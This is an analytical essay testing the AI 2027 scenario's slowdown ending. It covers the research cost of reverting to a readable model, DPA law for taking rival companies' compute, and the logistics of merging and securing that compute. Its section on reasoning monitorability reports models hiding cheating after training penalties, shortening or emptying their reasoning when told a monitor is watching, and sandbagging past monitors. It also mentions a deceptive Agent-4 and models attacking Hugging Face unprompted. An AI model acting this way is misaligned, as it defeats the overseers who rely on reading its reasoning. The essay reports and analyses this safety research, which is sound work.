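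AI 2027 concedes that hundreds of top human researchers working alone would need many years for all this. It gives OpenBrain about two months because AIs do all the coding and most of the thinking. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, so two months equal 40 months of ordinary research, or a little over three years, which is at the low end of "many years". The estimate assumes that alignment research speeds up as much as the rest of AI research. It might not, because the researchers don't trust the AIs and so keep people in the process, and people read reports no faster than before.

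The method also has a weakness that more time would not fix. If researchers keep changing the training until the model's thoughts look right, they could end up with training that teaches the model good goals, or with training that teaches it to leave bad goals out of its reasoning. This is a weaker form of the selection that comes from scoring the thoughts directly. To tell which result they had, they would need evidence from outside the reasoning, for example from the interpretability techniques they have recovered from Agent-4.

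### What the detour costs against a rival two months behind

With Agent-4's research multiplier of 70, OpenBrain makes as much progress in a month as human researchers alone would make in 70 months, or almost six years. With Safer-1's multiplier of 20, it makes 20 months' worth. So OpenBrain gives up 50 months of human-pace progress for every month it relies on Safer-1 instead of Agent-4.

That has to be compared with the size of OpenBrain's lead. DeepCent's multiplier in August was 10, which OpenBrain had reached in June, so DeepCent's AIs were two months behind. OpenBrain worked at multipliers of 25 in August and 50 in September, so its two-month lead at the start of October was worth about 75 months of ordinary progress. Suppose DeepCent follows the same path two months later, reaching 25 in October, 50 in November and 70 in December, and OpenBrain makes no other progress in October because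 it is busy with Safer-1. The race would then go as follows, in months of ordinary progress.

| Month | OpenBrain gains | DeepCent gains | OpenBrain's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | – | – | 75 |
| October | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| November | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| December | 20 | 70 | −30 |

DeepCent catches up in the second week of December. This fits AI 2027, where the two companies have AIs of similar ability that month. If OpenBrain had carried on with Agent-4 at 70, it would have ended the year 140 months ahead. If it took two months to build Safer-1 instead of one, OpenBrain would lose its actual lead by the end of November.

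The real loss could be smaller. The multiplier leaves out the gains from adding chips, which account for about half of AI progress. Algorithms also run into limits. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give the example of a field where ordinary research would hit diminishing returns after five to ten years. At a multiplier of 70, AIs would get there in four to seven weeks, so some of the progress OpenBrain gives up in October may have been about to slow anyway. DeepCent, with only half of OpenBrain's compute, might also fall short of the pace assumed in the table, but it can't be far off, because its multiplier reaches 150 by February.

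### How much the written reasoning reveals

Going back is worth it only if people can learn what Safer-1 is up to by reading its thoughts. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper called the readable reasoning of current models a new and fragile opportunity for safety, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it. Its authors included Kokotajlo and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

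*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. Current networks have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, because they can do only a limited amount of thinking between one word and the next. They are also bad at keeping things out of their reasoning, even when told to. The paper lists four developments that could end this. The reasoning could drift away from plain English, training could put pressure on it directly, training aimed at something else could put pressure on it indirectly, or companies could move to designs that reason in number patterns instead of words.

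The evidence that monitoring helps is fairly strong. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, to catch it cheating on programming tasks. This worked far better than watching o3-mini's actions and answers, even though GPT-4o was the weaker model. OpenBrain relies on the same method when it has older models read what Agent-4's copies write to each other. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports a similar result from a larger set of tests. Written reasoning also helped investigators work out what had happened in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to.

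Training can destroy this evidence. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model in training for thinking openly about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning the cheating. OpenBrain's rule against training the thoughts to look nice is therefore sound, but a team rebuilding a model in three weeks is likely to make mistakes, and a mistake could break the rule.

The reasoning of OpenAI's models became harder to monitor in 2026 even though the company could find no such mistake, which is more worrying for Safer-1. One of OpenAI's tests measures how well a model can control its own reasoning, for example by writing it all in lower case or avoiding certain words. A low score is good, because a model that cannot control its reasoning probably cannot hide things in it. In March 2026 OpenAI found that its models scored low, and that their scores fell with further post-training. GPT-5.4 Thinking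 controlled its reasoning 0.3% of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

Six months later, on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. When asked not to think about a trivia question, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk and then answered correctly. OpenAI found that this ability grew during Astra's reinforcement learning, the reverse of the March pattern, and is still looking for the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that the model's architecture did not cause the increase.

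Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. In one test, OpenAI told it to attack a decoy target. When the company mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less, and some of its successful attacks at the highest settings included no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, was much harder to catch. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model's actions reveal little about sandbagging, because a deliberate failure looks like an honest one. In AI 2027, suspected sandbagging on safety research was one of the first warning signs about Agent-4.

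OpenAI told the model to misbehave in these tests, and Astra kept to safety restrictions better than Sol when left to itself, but the results still bear on the recipe for Safer-1. Paraphrasers guard against coded messages, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can do complicated reasoning in coded language. In an experiment with hidden mathematics problems, the monitor always noticed the extra work. Astra instead keeps its reasoning short or empty, which leaves paraphrasers little or nothing to reword. Having separate copies plan, explain and execute is more useful here, because they have to pass the plan for a large task between them in words. The older base model probably helps as well. OpenAI found that a model's control over its reasoning rose along with its ability to work without it, and a less capable base should have less of that ability.

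Nobody yet knows which part of reinforcement learning caused the change, though, and OpenBrain would be repeating that stage in October with largely the same training environment. Even if it removed the neuralese and followed every rule, it might still get a model whose reasoning reveals less than people think.

### Whether a 2026 model reasons in neuralese

AI 2027 forecast neuralese for the spring of 2027. GPT-6 Astra is a limited step towards it. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or looped transformers, in part of the model. An ordinary model sends each token through its stack of layers once, while a looped one sends it through the same block of layers several times before producing the next word, without writing out the intermediate results. Some researchers call those results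 neuralese.

Astra's loops do much less than Agent-3's. In AI 2027, Agent-3 passes number patterns from one step of reasoning to the next, so a long train of thought never has to become words. Astra's loops repeat work on one token at a time, and the model still writes out a chain of thought that OpenAI's monitors read. Pachocki said OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and that the hidden part is not much deeper than in GPT-4. No company has yet disclosed a frontier model with neuralese in the full sense that AI 2027 describes.

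The alarm was mostly about what comes next. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers one candidate. It builds on a Google DeepMind measure to estimate how many steps of thinking a model can do in a row without putting any into words. Redwood wants companies to disclose how far their designs allow such hidden reasoning.

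The design also affects the timetable. Agent-3 gets its neuralese after Agent-2's pretraining, so OpenBrain can go back to a base model without it. Loops are built into the network's layers, so a company that had pretrained all its recent models with them would probably have to find an older base model or spend months pretraining a new one. OpenBrain's one-month rebuild depends on someone having kept a capable model from before the switch to neuralese.

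*OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* predicted that models reasoning in words would never match the best human programmers, because the necessary pretraining would need more text than exists. If so, OpenBrain would have to invent a new readable architecture before it could begin on Safer-1. The prediction was based on signs in mid-2025 that AI progress was slowing, but progress since then has been much faster than it allowed. A laboratory that gives up readable designs early and does all its later work on the alternative would still have to develop a new readable architecture first.

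### Why a laboratory would hesitate to go back

In September 2026, OpenAI could have had more readable reasoning simply by keeping GPT-5.6 Sol as its best model and holding Astra back. It had measured a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could read Astra, but released it anyway on the grounds that it behaves better. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring decline further, past a limit, unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not said where the limit is.

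Companies also have a financial reason not to go back to a fully readable design, which would raise the cost of each answer and make their models easier to copy. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning is harder for rivals to copy by training their own models on it, as American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing.

Pachocki wrote in his essay *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing", as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. According to AInauten's summary, also titled *An Alien Mind*, he thinks alignment and monitoring are still too poorly solved, at every laboratory, for anyone to go on scaling as fast as possible. Until companies settle on common safety rules, with outside auditors or governments to enforce them, he expects it to become normal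 for laboratories to slow down by choice.

Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited that decision in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Such a promise is easiest to keep when a company is well ahead or its rivals have made the same one. In the scenario, OpenBrain in October 2027 is two months ahead of a competitor that has promised nothing. OpenBrain's chief executive wants to continue at almost full speed, and the company goes back to a weaker model only after a committee that includes government officials votes to slow down.

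## The legal power to take rival companies' compute

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain loses much of its lead by spending a month on a weaker model. In November 2027 the president tries to make up the loss by using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

The president begins by negotiating with the heads of the rival companies. They trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does, but they accept a "soft nationalization" in return for concessions. According to a footnote, the plan is politically and legally possible only because the companies cooperate by not suing and by accepting token payments.

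The order therefore depends on a 1950 statute and on the consent of executives at five companies. Because the statute fits the plan poorly, the order relies heavily on their consent.

### What the Act allows, title by title

Congress passed the DPA, which had seven titles, early in the Korean War. Title II allowed the president to requisition private property, but Congress let it and three other titles expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Since then, the Act has not expressly authorised the government to take a company's chips or data centres.

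The remaining powers of compulsion are in Title I, on priorities and allocations. The president can make a company fill a defence order before its other orders, and agencies use this power regularly. The president can also make a company accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as national defence requires. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls the priority power well established and the others largely untested. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but has otherwise rarely used it.

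A priority order would be the simplest way to get OpenBrain more compute. OpenBrain has a defence contract, and under Commerce Department regulations a contractor with a priority order passes the priority on to its suppliers. OpenBrain could order computing time from a cloud company, which would have to serve it before other customers. The regulations generally give a company 10 working days to accept or reject an order with the highest rating, so OpenBrain would have an answer in November. The supplier would keep its chips and charge its usual price. But unless Commerce directs otherwise, a company can normally refuse an order for something it doesn't sell, so a laboratory that uses all its chips itself could refuse.

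Allocation comes closer to what the scenario describes, because it could also stop the rivals' projects. Commerce's regulations provide for directives that require a company to stop making something or to use its facilities for something else. To allocate a material across the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. A president could probably make that finding about AI chips in good faith. But when an allocation disrupts the civilian market, the president must also leave businesses a fair share of the civilian supply as far as practicable, and giving most of five companies' chips to their strongest competitor would be hard to call fair.

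Neither power clearly allows a transfer of ownership. The president might be able to order the rivals to let OpenBrain use their chips, but selling the chips to OpenBrain probably requires the owners to agree. The five companies may not own the chips they use. OpenBrain gets its own 20% of world compute in collaboration with a large cloud provider, and if its rivals also rent their chips, the order would have to go to the companies that own them.

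Under Title III, the government can fund companies to expand production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists the limits on this money. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for any one shortage need an act of Congress, although the president can waive such limits in a national emergency. The fund that pays for them can carry over only $750 million from one year to the next. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for DPA programmes in the 2027 fiscal year, but more than half of that is for chemicals, strategic materials, missiles and munitions. Title III could help OpenBrain borrow, but the company would hardly need that help, since the scenario values it at $10 trillion by February 2028.

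Title VII has the general provisions. One lets the government demand information from companies, and the Biden administration used it to make AI developers report on their training runs. Another lets competitors coordinate through voluntary agreements, with the president's approval and a defence against antitrust suits. Five rivals that gave most of their chips to the market leader would want that defence, but they would have to wait for it because the law requires consultation with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, open meetings and published notices. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency took from May to August to make such an agreement with suppliers of medical goods.

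The first step can be quick. In a memorandum of 11 June 2026 on munitions, President Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The Act requires a finding in those words before the government can start talks on a voluntary agreement. The officials who drafted the DPA plan in August 2027 could have started talks then, but the rivals would have learned of the plan three months early.

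### An Act that keeps running out

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, but it let the Act lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* warned contractors that the second lapse had removed most of the government's authority under the Act, including its power to issue priority ratings.

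Congress has since extended the Act twice, first to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated 2 August for a stopgap spending law, set a new expiry date of 11 December 2026. The stopgap became law in early September, after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The same draft extended a cybersecurity law to 11 December, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November, in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, that this extension is in force. The Act is therefore very probably in force too, but only until 11 December unless Congress extends it again.

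A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and limit the priority powers in Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Grabow (2026) argues against broad use of the Act. He argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising industries they favour.

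The new condition would barely delay a president, because declaring a national emergency takes only a signature. But if the Act expired at the end of September 2027 and Congress took as long to renew it as it did in 2025, the president would have no compulsory powers under it until almost the middle of November. The provision on voluntary agreements would remain in force because it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

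### The threat to Anthropic in February 2026

The closest thing to a test of the DPA against an AI company came in February 2026 and ended without an order. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude models for national security work. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

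On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic didn't agree by then, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the DPA to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation instead of using the DPA, three days after he had threatened to do one or the other.

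The two threats contradicted each other, because using the DPA would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation labelled it a danger. This contradiction later helped Anthropic in court. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin cited the DPA proposal as evidence that officials did not genuinely fear sabotage. She also noted that a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

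Two courts have heard the dispute because the Pentagon made two designations. These rest on separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In March, 17 days after the company sued, Lin granted an injunction in California that covered only the first designation. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond before acting, and had gone beyond the statute on supply chain risks.

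The challenge to the second designation went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a military conflict. Their ruling left the second designation in force but did not affect the California injunction. The same court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), and Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in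 favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A company that goes to court can therefore win within three weeks and still be under a similar order nine months later. The threat also failed to persuade Anthropic, which refused after two days. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to give up a principle and offered little in return, whereas the scenario's president gives the five rivals seats on the committee that will control superintelligence.

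### Whether the argument is easier for chips than for Claude

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote his analysis the day after Hegseth's threat. He thought the outcome would depend on whether the Act lets the government demand a product a company doesn't make, and on whether the Pentagon was demanding one. If the Pentagon only wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was asking for the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it sold no such service to anyone. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, that would look much more like a new product, and might also raise a free speech problem.

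James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that federal agencies read the Act as covering products a company doesn't ordinarily make, but he thinks Congress would have needed to state that clearly. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that vague wording gives the executive vast powers, also favours a narrow reading. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought that neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein judged that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

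An order for compute avoids much of this difficulty. Cloud companies already sell computing time, and the law lets the president allocate "facilities". Chips in a data centre resemble the copper and aluminium allocated in the 1950s more than a retrained model does. The government would therefore have a better case for making rivals share their capacity than it had for changing Anthropic's terms.

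The government would have a weaker legal case for the rest of the plan. The courts have never decided whether the allocation power lets a president close a company's main line of research and give its equipment to a competitor. Congress once gave presidents a power to requisition property and then let it expire, and judges would probably hesitate to read the same power into the word "allocate". The size of the transfer, about 30% of the world's AI compute, would also invite an objection under the major questions doctrine.

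### Three takeovers compared by days

In 1917 and 1952, the federal government took control of large companies within two days, weeks before Congress or the courts settled the matter. In 2009, it waited for a judge's approval before taking control.

After wartime traffic jammed the railroads in 1917, President Woodrow Wilson proclaimed on 26 December that the government would take them over, and it did so at noon on 28 December. His authority was fairly clear, because a law of August 1916 let the president take control of transport systems in wartime. The railroads kept running with the same staff. In the Federal Control Act of 21 March 1918, Congress promised each company a yearly payment based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917.

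In 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills without a law authorizing it, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. On the evening of 8 April he ordered the commerce secretary to take over the mills at midnight, and the companies' presidents kept running them as government managers. The companies asked for a restraining order overnight, and a judge refused it the next day. Another judge ruled the seizure illegal on 29 April, but the appeals court suspended that ruling a day later. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president could not seize the mills without authority from Congress.

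The DPA's requisition power was still in force at the time, but the government had chosen not to use it. Its lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis which was at hand". Congress dropped that power the following year, so a president in 2027 could not use it.

In 2009 the government took over General Motors with the agreement of its management. GM had relied on federal loans since December 2008, and at the end of March the Obama administration rejected its recovery plan and gave it 60 days to produce a better one. GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June. On 5 July a judge approved the sale of its better assets to a new company backed by the Treasury, over the objections of some creditors, and the sale closed on 10 July.

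| Takeover | Start | Control changes hands | Law or court settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Proclamation, 26 December 1917 | 2 days | 85 days, when Congress sets the payment |
| Steel mills | Executive order, 8 April 1952 | Hours | 55 days, when the Supreme Court ends the seizure |
| General Motors | Bankruptcy filing, 1 June 2009 | 39 days | 34 days, when a judge approves the sale |

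GM took the longest to change hands, but it was the only case in which ownership changed. The railroads and steel mills still belonged to their shareholders, who eventually got them back. The transfer in AI 2027 is meant to be a sale, so GM is the closest match. Even with a willing seller, a willing buyer and months of preparation, that sale took more than the 30 days in November 2027. Bankruptcy also helped, because it put every objection before one judge, who could transfer the assets free of most old claims. Nothing in the scenario suggests that OpenBrain's rivals are bankrupt.

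### If the companies consent

The heads of the five companies can promise not to sue, but they can't make that promise for their shareholders, lenders or customers. In June 2026 Anthropic obeyed the export order without suing, and one of its customers sued instead.

Shareholders would have the strongest complaint, because directors who sell a company's most valuable equipment for a token payment and then take senior posts with the buyer have an obvious conflict of interest. If the chips made up most of a company's business, Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, would also require a shareholder vote with at least 20 days' notice. A very large company for which AI was only one division could probably sell its chips without a vote. Lenders would have claims too, since companies often borrow against their chips.

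A DPA order would be useful even if nobody resisted it. The Act protects companies from liability for damages when they comply with an order, and directors could tell shareholders that the government left them no choice. That defence would be weaker if it became known that the directors had negotiated the order in return for jobs.

The token payments are probably an unnecessary risk. OpenBrain could pay with its own shares, which investors would value highly once it controlled half the world's compute. Shareholders in the rival companies would then gain from the merger and have much less reason to fight it. The companies would still have to agree on what the chips were worth, and a fair valuation of five large businesses could easily take a month.

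Antitrust review would also take some time. Large mergers normally have a 30-day waiting period, though the agencies can end it early, and a president who wanted the deal would presumably ask them to. States and private competitors could still sue.

If the companies consent, contracts giving OpenBrain the use of their chips need little more than a few signatures and a priority order. Lawyers could finish them in two or three weeks if officials had drafts ready from August. A sale of the chips would more likely take one to three months. OpenBrain needs only the use of the chips to have its fivefold advantage over DeepCent in December, so the scenario's dates are legally plausible if the president settles for a lease in November and leaves the sale until later.

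### If one company refuses

The merger adds 30 percentage points to OpenBrain's share of world compute, or about six from each of the five companies if they are equal in size. If one company refused, OpenBrain would have about 44% instead of 50%, still more than four times China's share. The president could leave that company alone, but it could then continue the kind of project that the others had closed, and they might regret having agreed.

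If the president orders the transfer anyway, the company's best move is to comply under protest, as Bullock recommended to Anthropic, because wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. It would then immediately ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant a restraining order within days, though the steel companies' request failed in 1952. If the company's request also failed, it could seek a preliminary injunction. Anthropic won one 17 days after it sued, and the steel companies won one 21 days after Truman's order. If the president acted in the first week of November, a judge could halt the transfer before the end of the month, but an appeals court could suspend that ruling within a day, as one did in the steel case.

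A judge's decision would depend mainly on whether Congress had authorised the transfer. A company usually can't stop a lawful taking of its property, because it can sue for compensation afterwards, a rule the Supreme Court restated in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). If the DPA doesn't cover the transfer, the government can't defend it by promising compensation, and the court can stop it as the Supreme Court stopped the steel seizure. So the court's reading of the disputed word "allocate" would decide whether the company got its chips back or only received compensation.

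The judge would also weigh the harm to each side. The company could argue that losing its whole AI project to a competitor would be hard to repair with money and much worse than the harm Anthropic faced in April. It could add that OpenBrain was a poor choice to receive everyone's chips, since it was the only one of the six that had just shut down an AI that was deceiving it. The government would point to DeepCent. Judges have often deferred to that kind of argument in or near wartime, but they might need to hear the evidence about Agent-4 in secret, which would slow the case.

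A delay of a few weeks would help the government, because a court can order the return of the chips but can't undo the research OpenBrain did on them. With Safer-1's progress multiplier of 20, the 17 days Anthropic waited for its injunction would equal about 11 months of ordinary research.

Compensation would be expensive but wouldn't delay the transfer, because the government doesn't have to pay in advance. The Fifth Amendment entitles the owner to a fair market price, or a fair rent if the government takes the chips only temporarily, and the government would owe this even though OpenBrain got them. The company would sue in the Court of Federal Claims, probably for years, over how to price chips in a market where the government had just moved a third of the supply.

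The company might get no compensation if the government closed its research project. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to more useful work. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court decided that the government owed them nothing, because it had never taken possession of the mines or used them.

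## Merging the compute, the staff and the oversight

Once OpenBrain has leased its rivals' chips, someone still has to stop the work running on them, load OpenBrain's work and protect it from Chinese spies. The rivals' researchers then have to pass security checks, and a committee of executives and officials has to learn to run the combined project. In the scenario, most of this has to happen by December 2027, when OpenBrain has its fivefold advantage over DeepCent.

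### Where the extra compute comes from

In AI 2027, American companies hold 70% of the world's compute. OpenBrain starts with 20% of the world total, twice China's share, and the merger raises that to 50%. Other American companies keep the remaining 20%.

OpenBrain's advantage depends on how much of the new compute it gets working. By the end of December, it would have 30% of the world's compute if a third of the new compute were running, and 40% if two thirds were. Those totals are three and four times China's share, so even a half-finished merger would help a good deal.

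Judging by real figures, a combined 50% of the world's AI compute looks possible but high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably still used less than half. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to keep growing faster than the world total in 2026, so six leading companies might well use half of it by late 2027.

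But that estimate covers everything the companies do, including answering their customers' questions. If OpenBrain's rivals resemble these companies, closing the rivals' research projects would not free enough chips, and OpenBrain would also need most of the chips the rivals use to serve the public. The rivals probably rent many of these chips, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

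### From signing a lease to using the chips

The best real precedent is a deal between two rivals, Anthropic and SpaceX. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had acquired his AI laboratory xAI and with it the Colossus data centres in Memphis. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* promised access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". xAI kept running on Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

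Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* that the deal soon grew to about 325,000 chips. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* and found that Anthropic paid a reduced fee while capacity ramped up in May and June, then $1.25 billion a month. So the transfer took roughly eight weeks. At that speed, a lease signed in mid-November 2027 would reach full capacity in mid-January 2028.

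OpenBrain's merger is much bigger. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2024, in late 2025, and has that at least double during 2026. The merger adds 30 percentage points to OpenBrain's 20% share of compute, which comes to at least 7.5 million H100s. That is more than 20 leases of the SpaceX size by chip count, although newer chips count for more than one H100 each. The size is less of a problem than it looks because several owners could hand over their chips at the same time.

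The chips also have to exist already. Google has its own lease with SpaceX, but according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, it pays the full rate only from October 2026 because SpaceX first had to add the capacity. An order in November 2027 could not speed up a data centre that was still waiting for power.

Existing customers are a more serious obstacle. Anthropic rented Colossus to serve its subscribers after its usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, when it had planned for tenfold. Companies in that position have no idle chips to give up. Their leases also protect them. As of October 2026, neither SpaceX nor Anthropic could cancel their two agreements before January and March 2027, and either company would then have to give 90 days' notice. Under similar terms, notice given on 1 November 2027 would free the chips at the end of January 2028. A DPA order could override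 the notice period and protect the landlord from damages, but the customers would still lose their service. OpenBrain would probably take the research chips first and leave most of the others in place until the new year.

### Different chips in different places

Chips from different makers need different software. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share of the AI compute sold since 2022 at about 25%. Three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, which it designs itself, while the other big owners mostly use Nvidia's chips. TPUs therefore make up nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute. If one of the five rivals were a company like Google, OpenBrain would have to adapt its code to that company's own chips or leave them idle.

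Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, but it took years to build up that ability. A team new to a chip might need a few weeks to get a finished model running on it, and probably months to train a large one. OpenBrain has an advantage because the merger brings in its rivals' engineers, who know the chips.

SpaceX had trouble even with chips from a single maker. Colossus 1 mixes several generations of Nvidia hardware on an ageing network. Drawing on a Bloomberg report, Constantin (2026) writes in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that signals between the site and two campuses more than 10 miles away were delayed, and that SpaceX rented the site out because it could not get it to work for its own models. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has spent billions on fibre so that its campuses work almost as if they were next door. Its rivals' sites would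 not be on that network in November.

Fast links between sites matter mainly for training one big model across several data centres. Running many separate copies of a model doesn't need them, and neither do most small experiments. Anthropic could use Colossus 1 to serve subscribers for the same reason. Since OpenBrain mostly wants the chips to run copies of Safer-1 and test their ideas, it could put scattered data centres to work within weeks.

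Together, the real cases suggest that OpenBrain could be using a third to a half of its rivals' compute by the end of December, and most of it by spring. That would make its advantage three or three and a half times instead of five. AI 2027 gives China much longer to do the same job. The Chinese leader starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and the best researchers take about a year to merge into the DeepCent group. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own work. They don't share model weights or divide up tasks between their data centres until the end of 2026.

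### Five levels of security

More compute helps little if China can steal what runs on it. AI 2027 has "extreme security measures" in place by December, which it rates at SL4–5. These security levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identified 38 ways to attack a laboratory, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* recounts, and defined five levels by the attackers each should stop. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, summarises these attackers.

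| Level | Attackers the laboratory can stop | Budget of one attack | People and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | About 10 people, several months |
| SL4 | Foreign intelligence agencies on ordinary operations | Up to $10 million | About 100 people, a year |
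| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | About 1,000 people, several years |

Laboratories were far from the top of this table when these sources appeared. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, includes a guess that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. No company publishes its level, so outsiders can only estimate.

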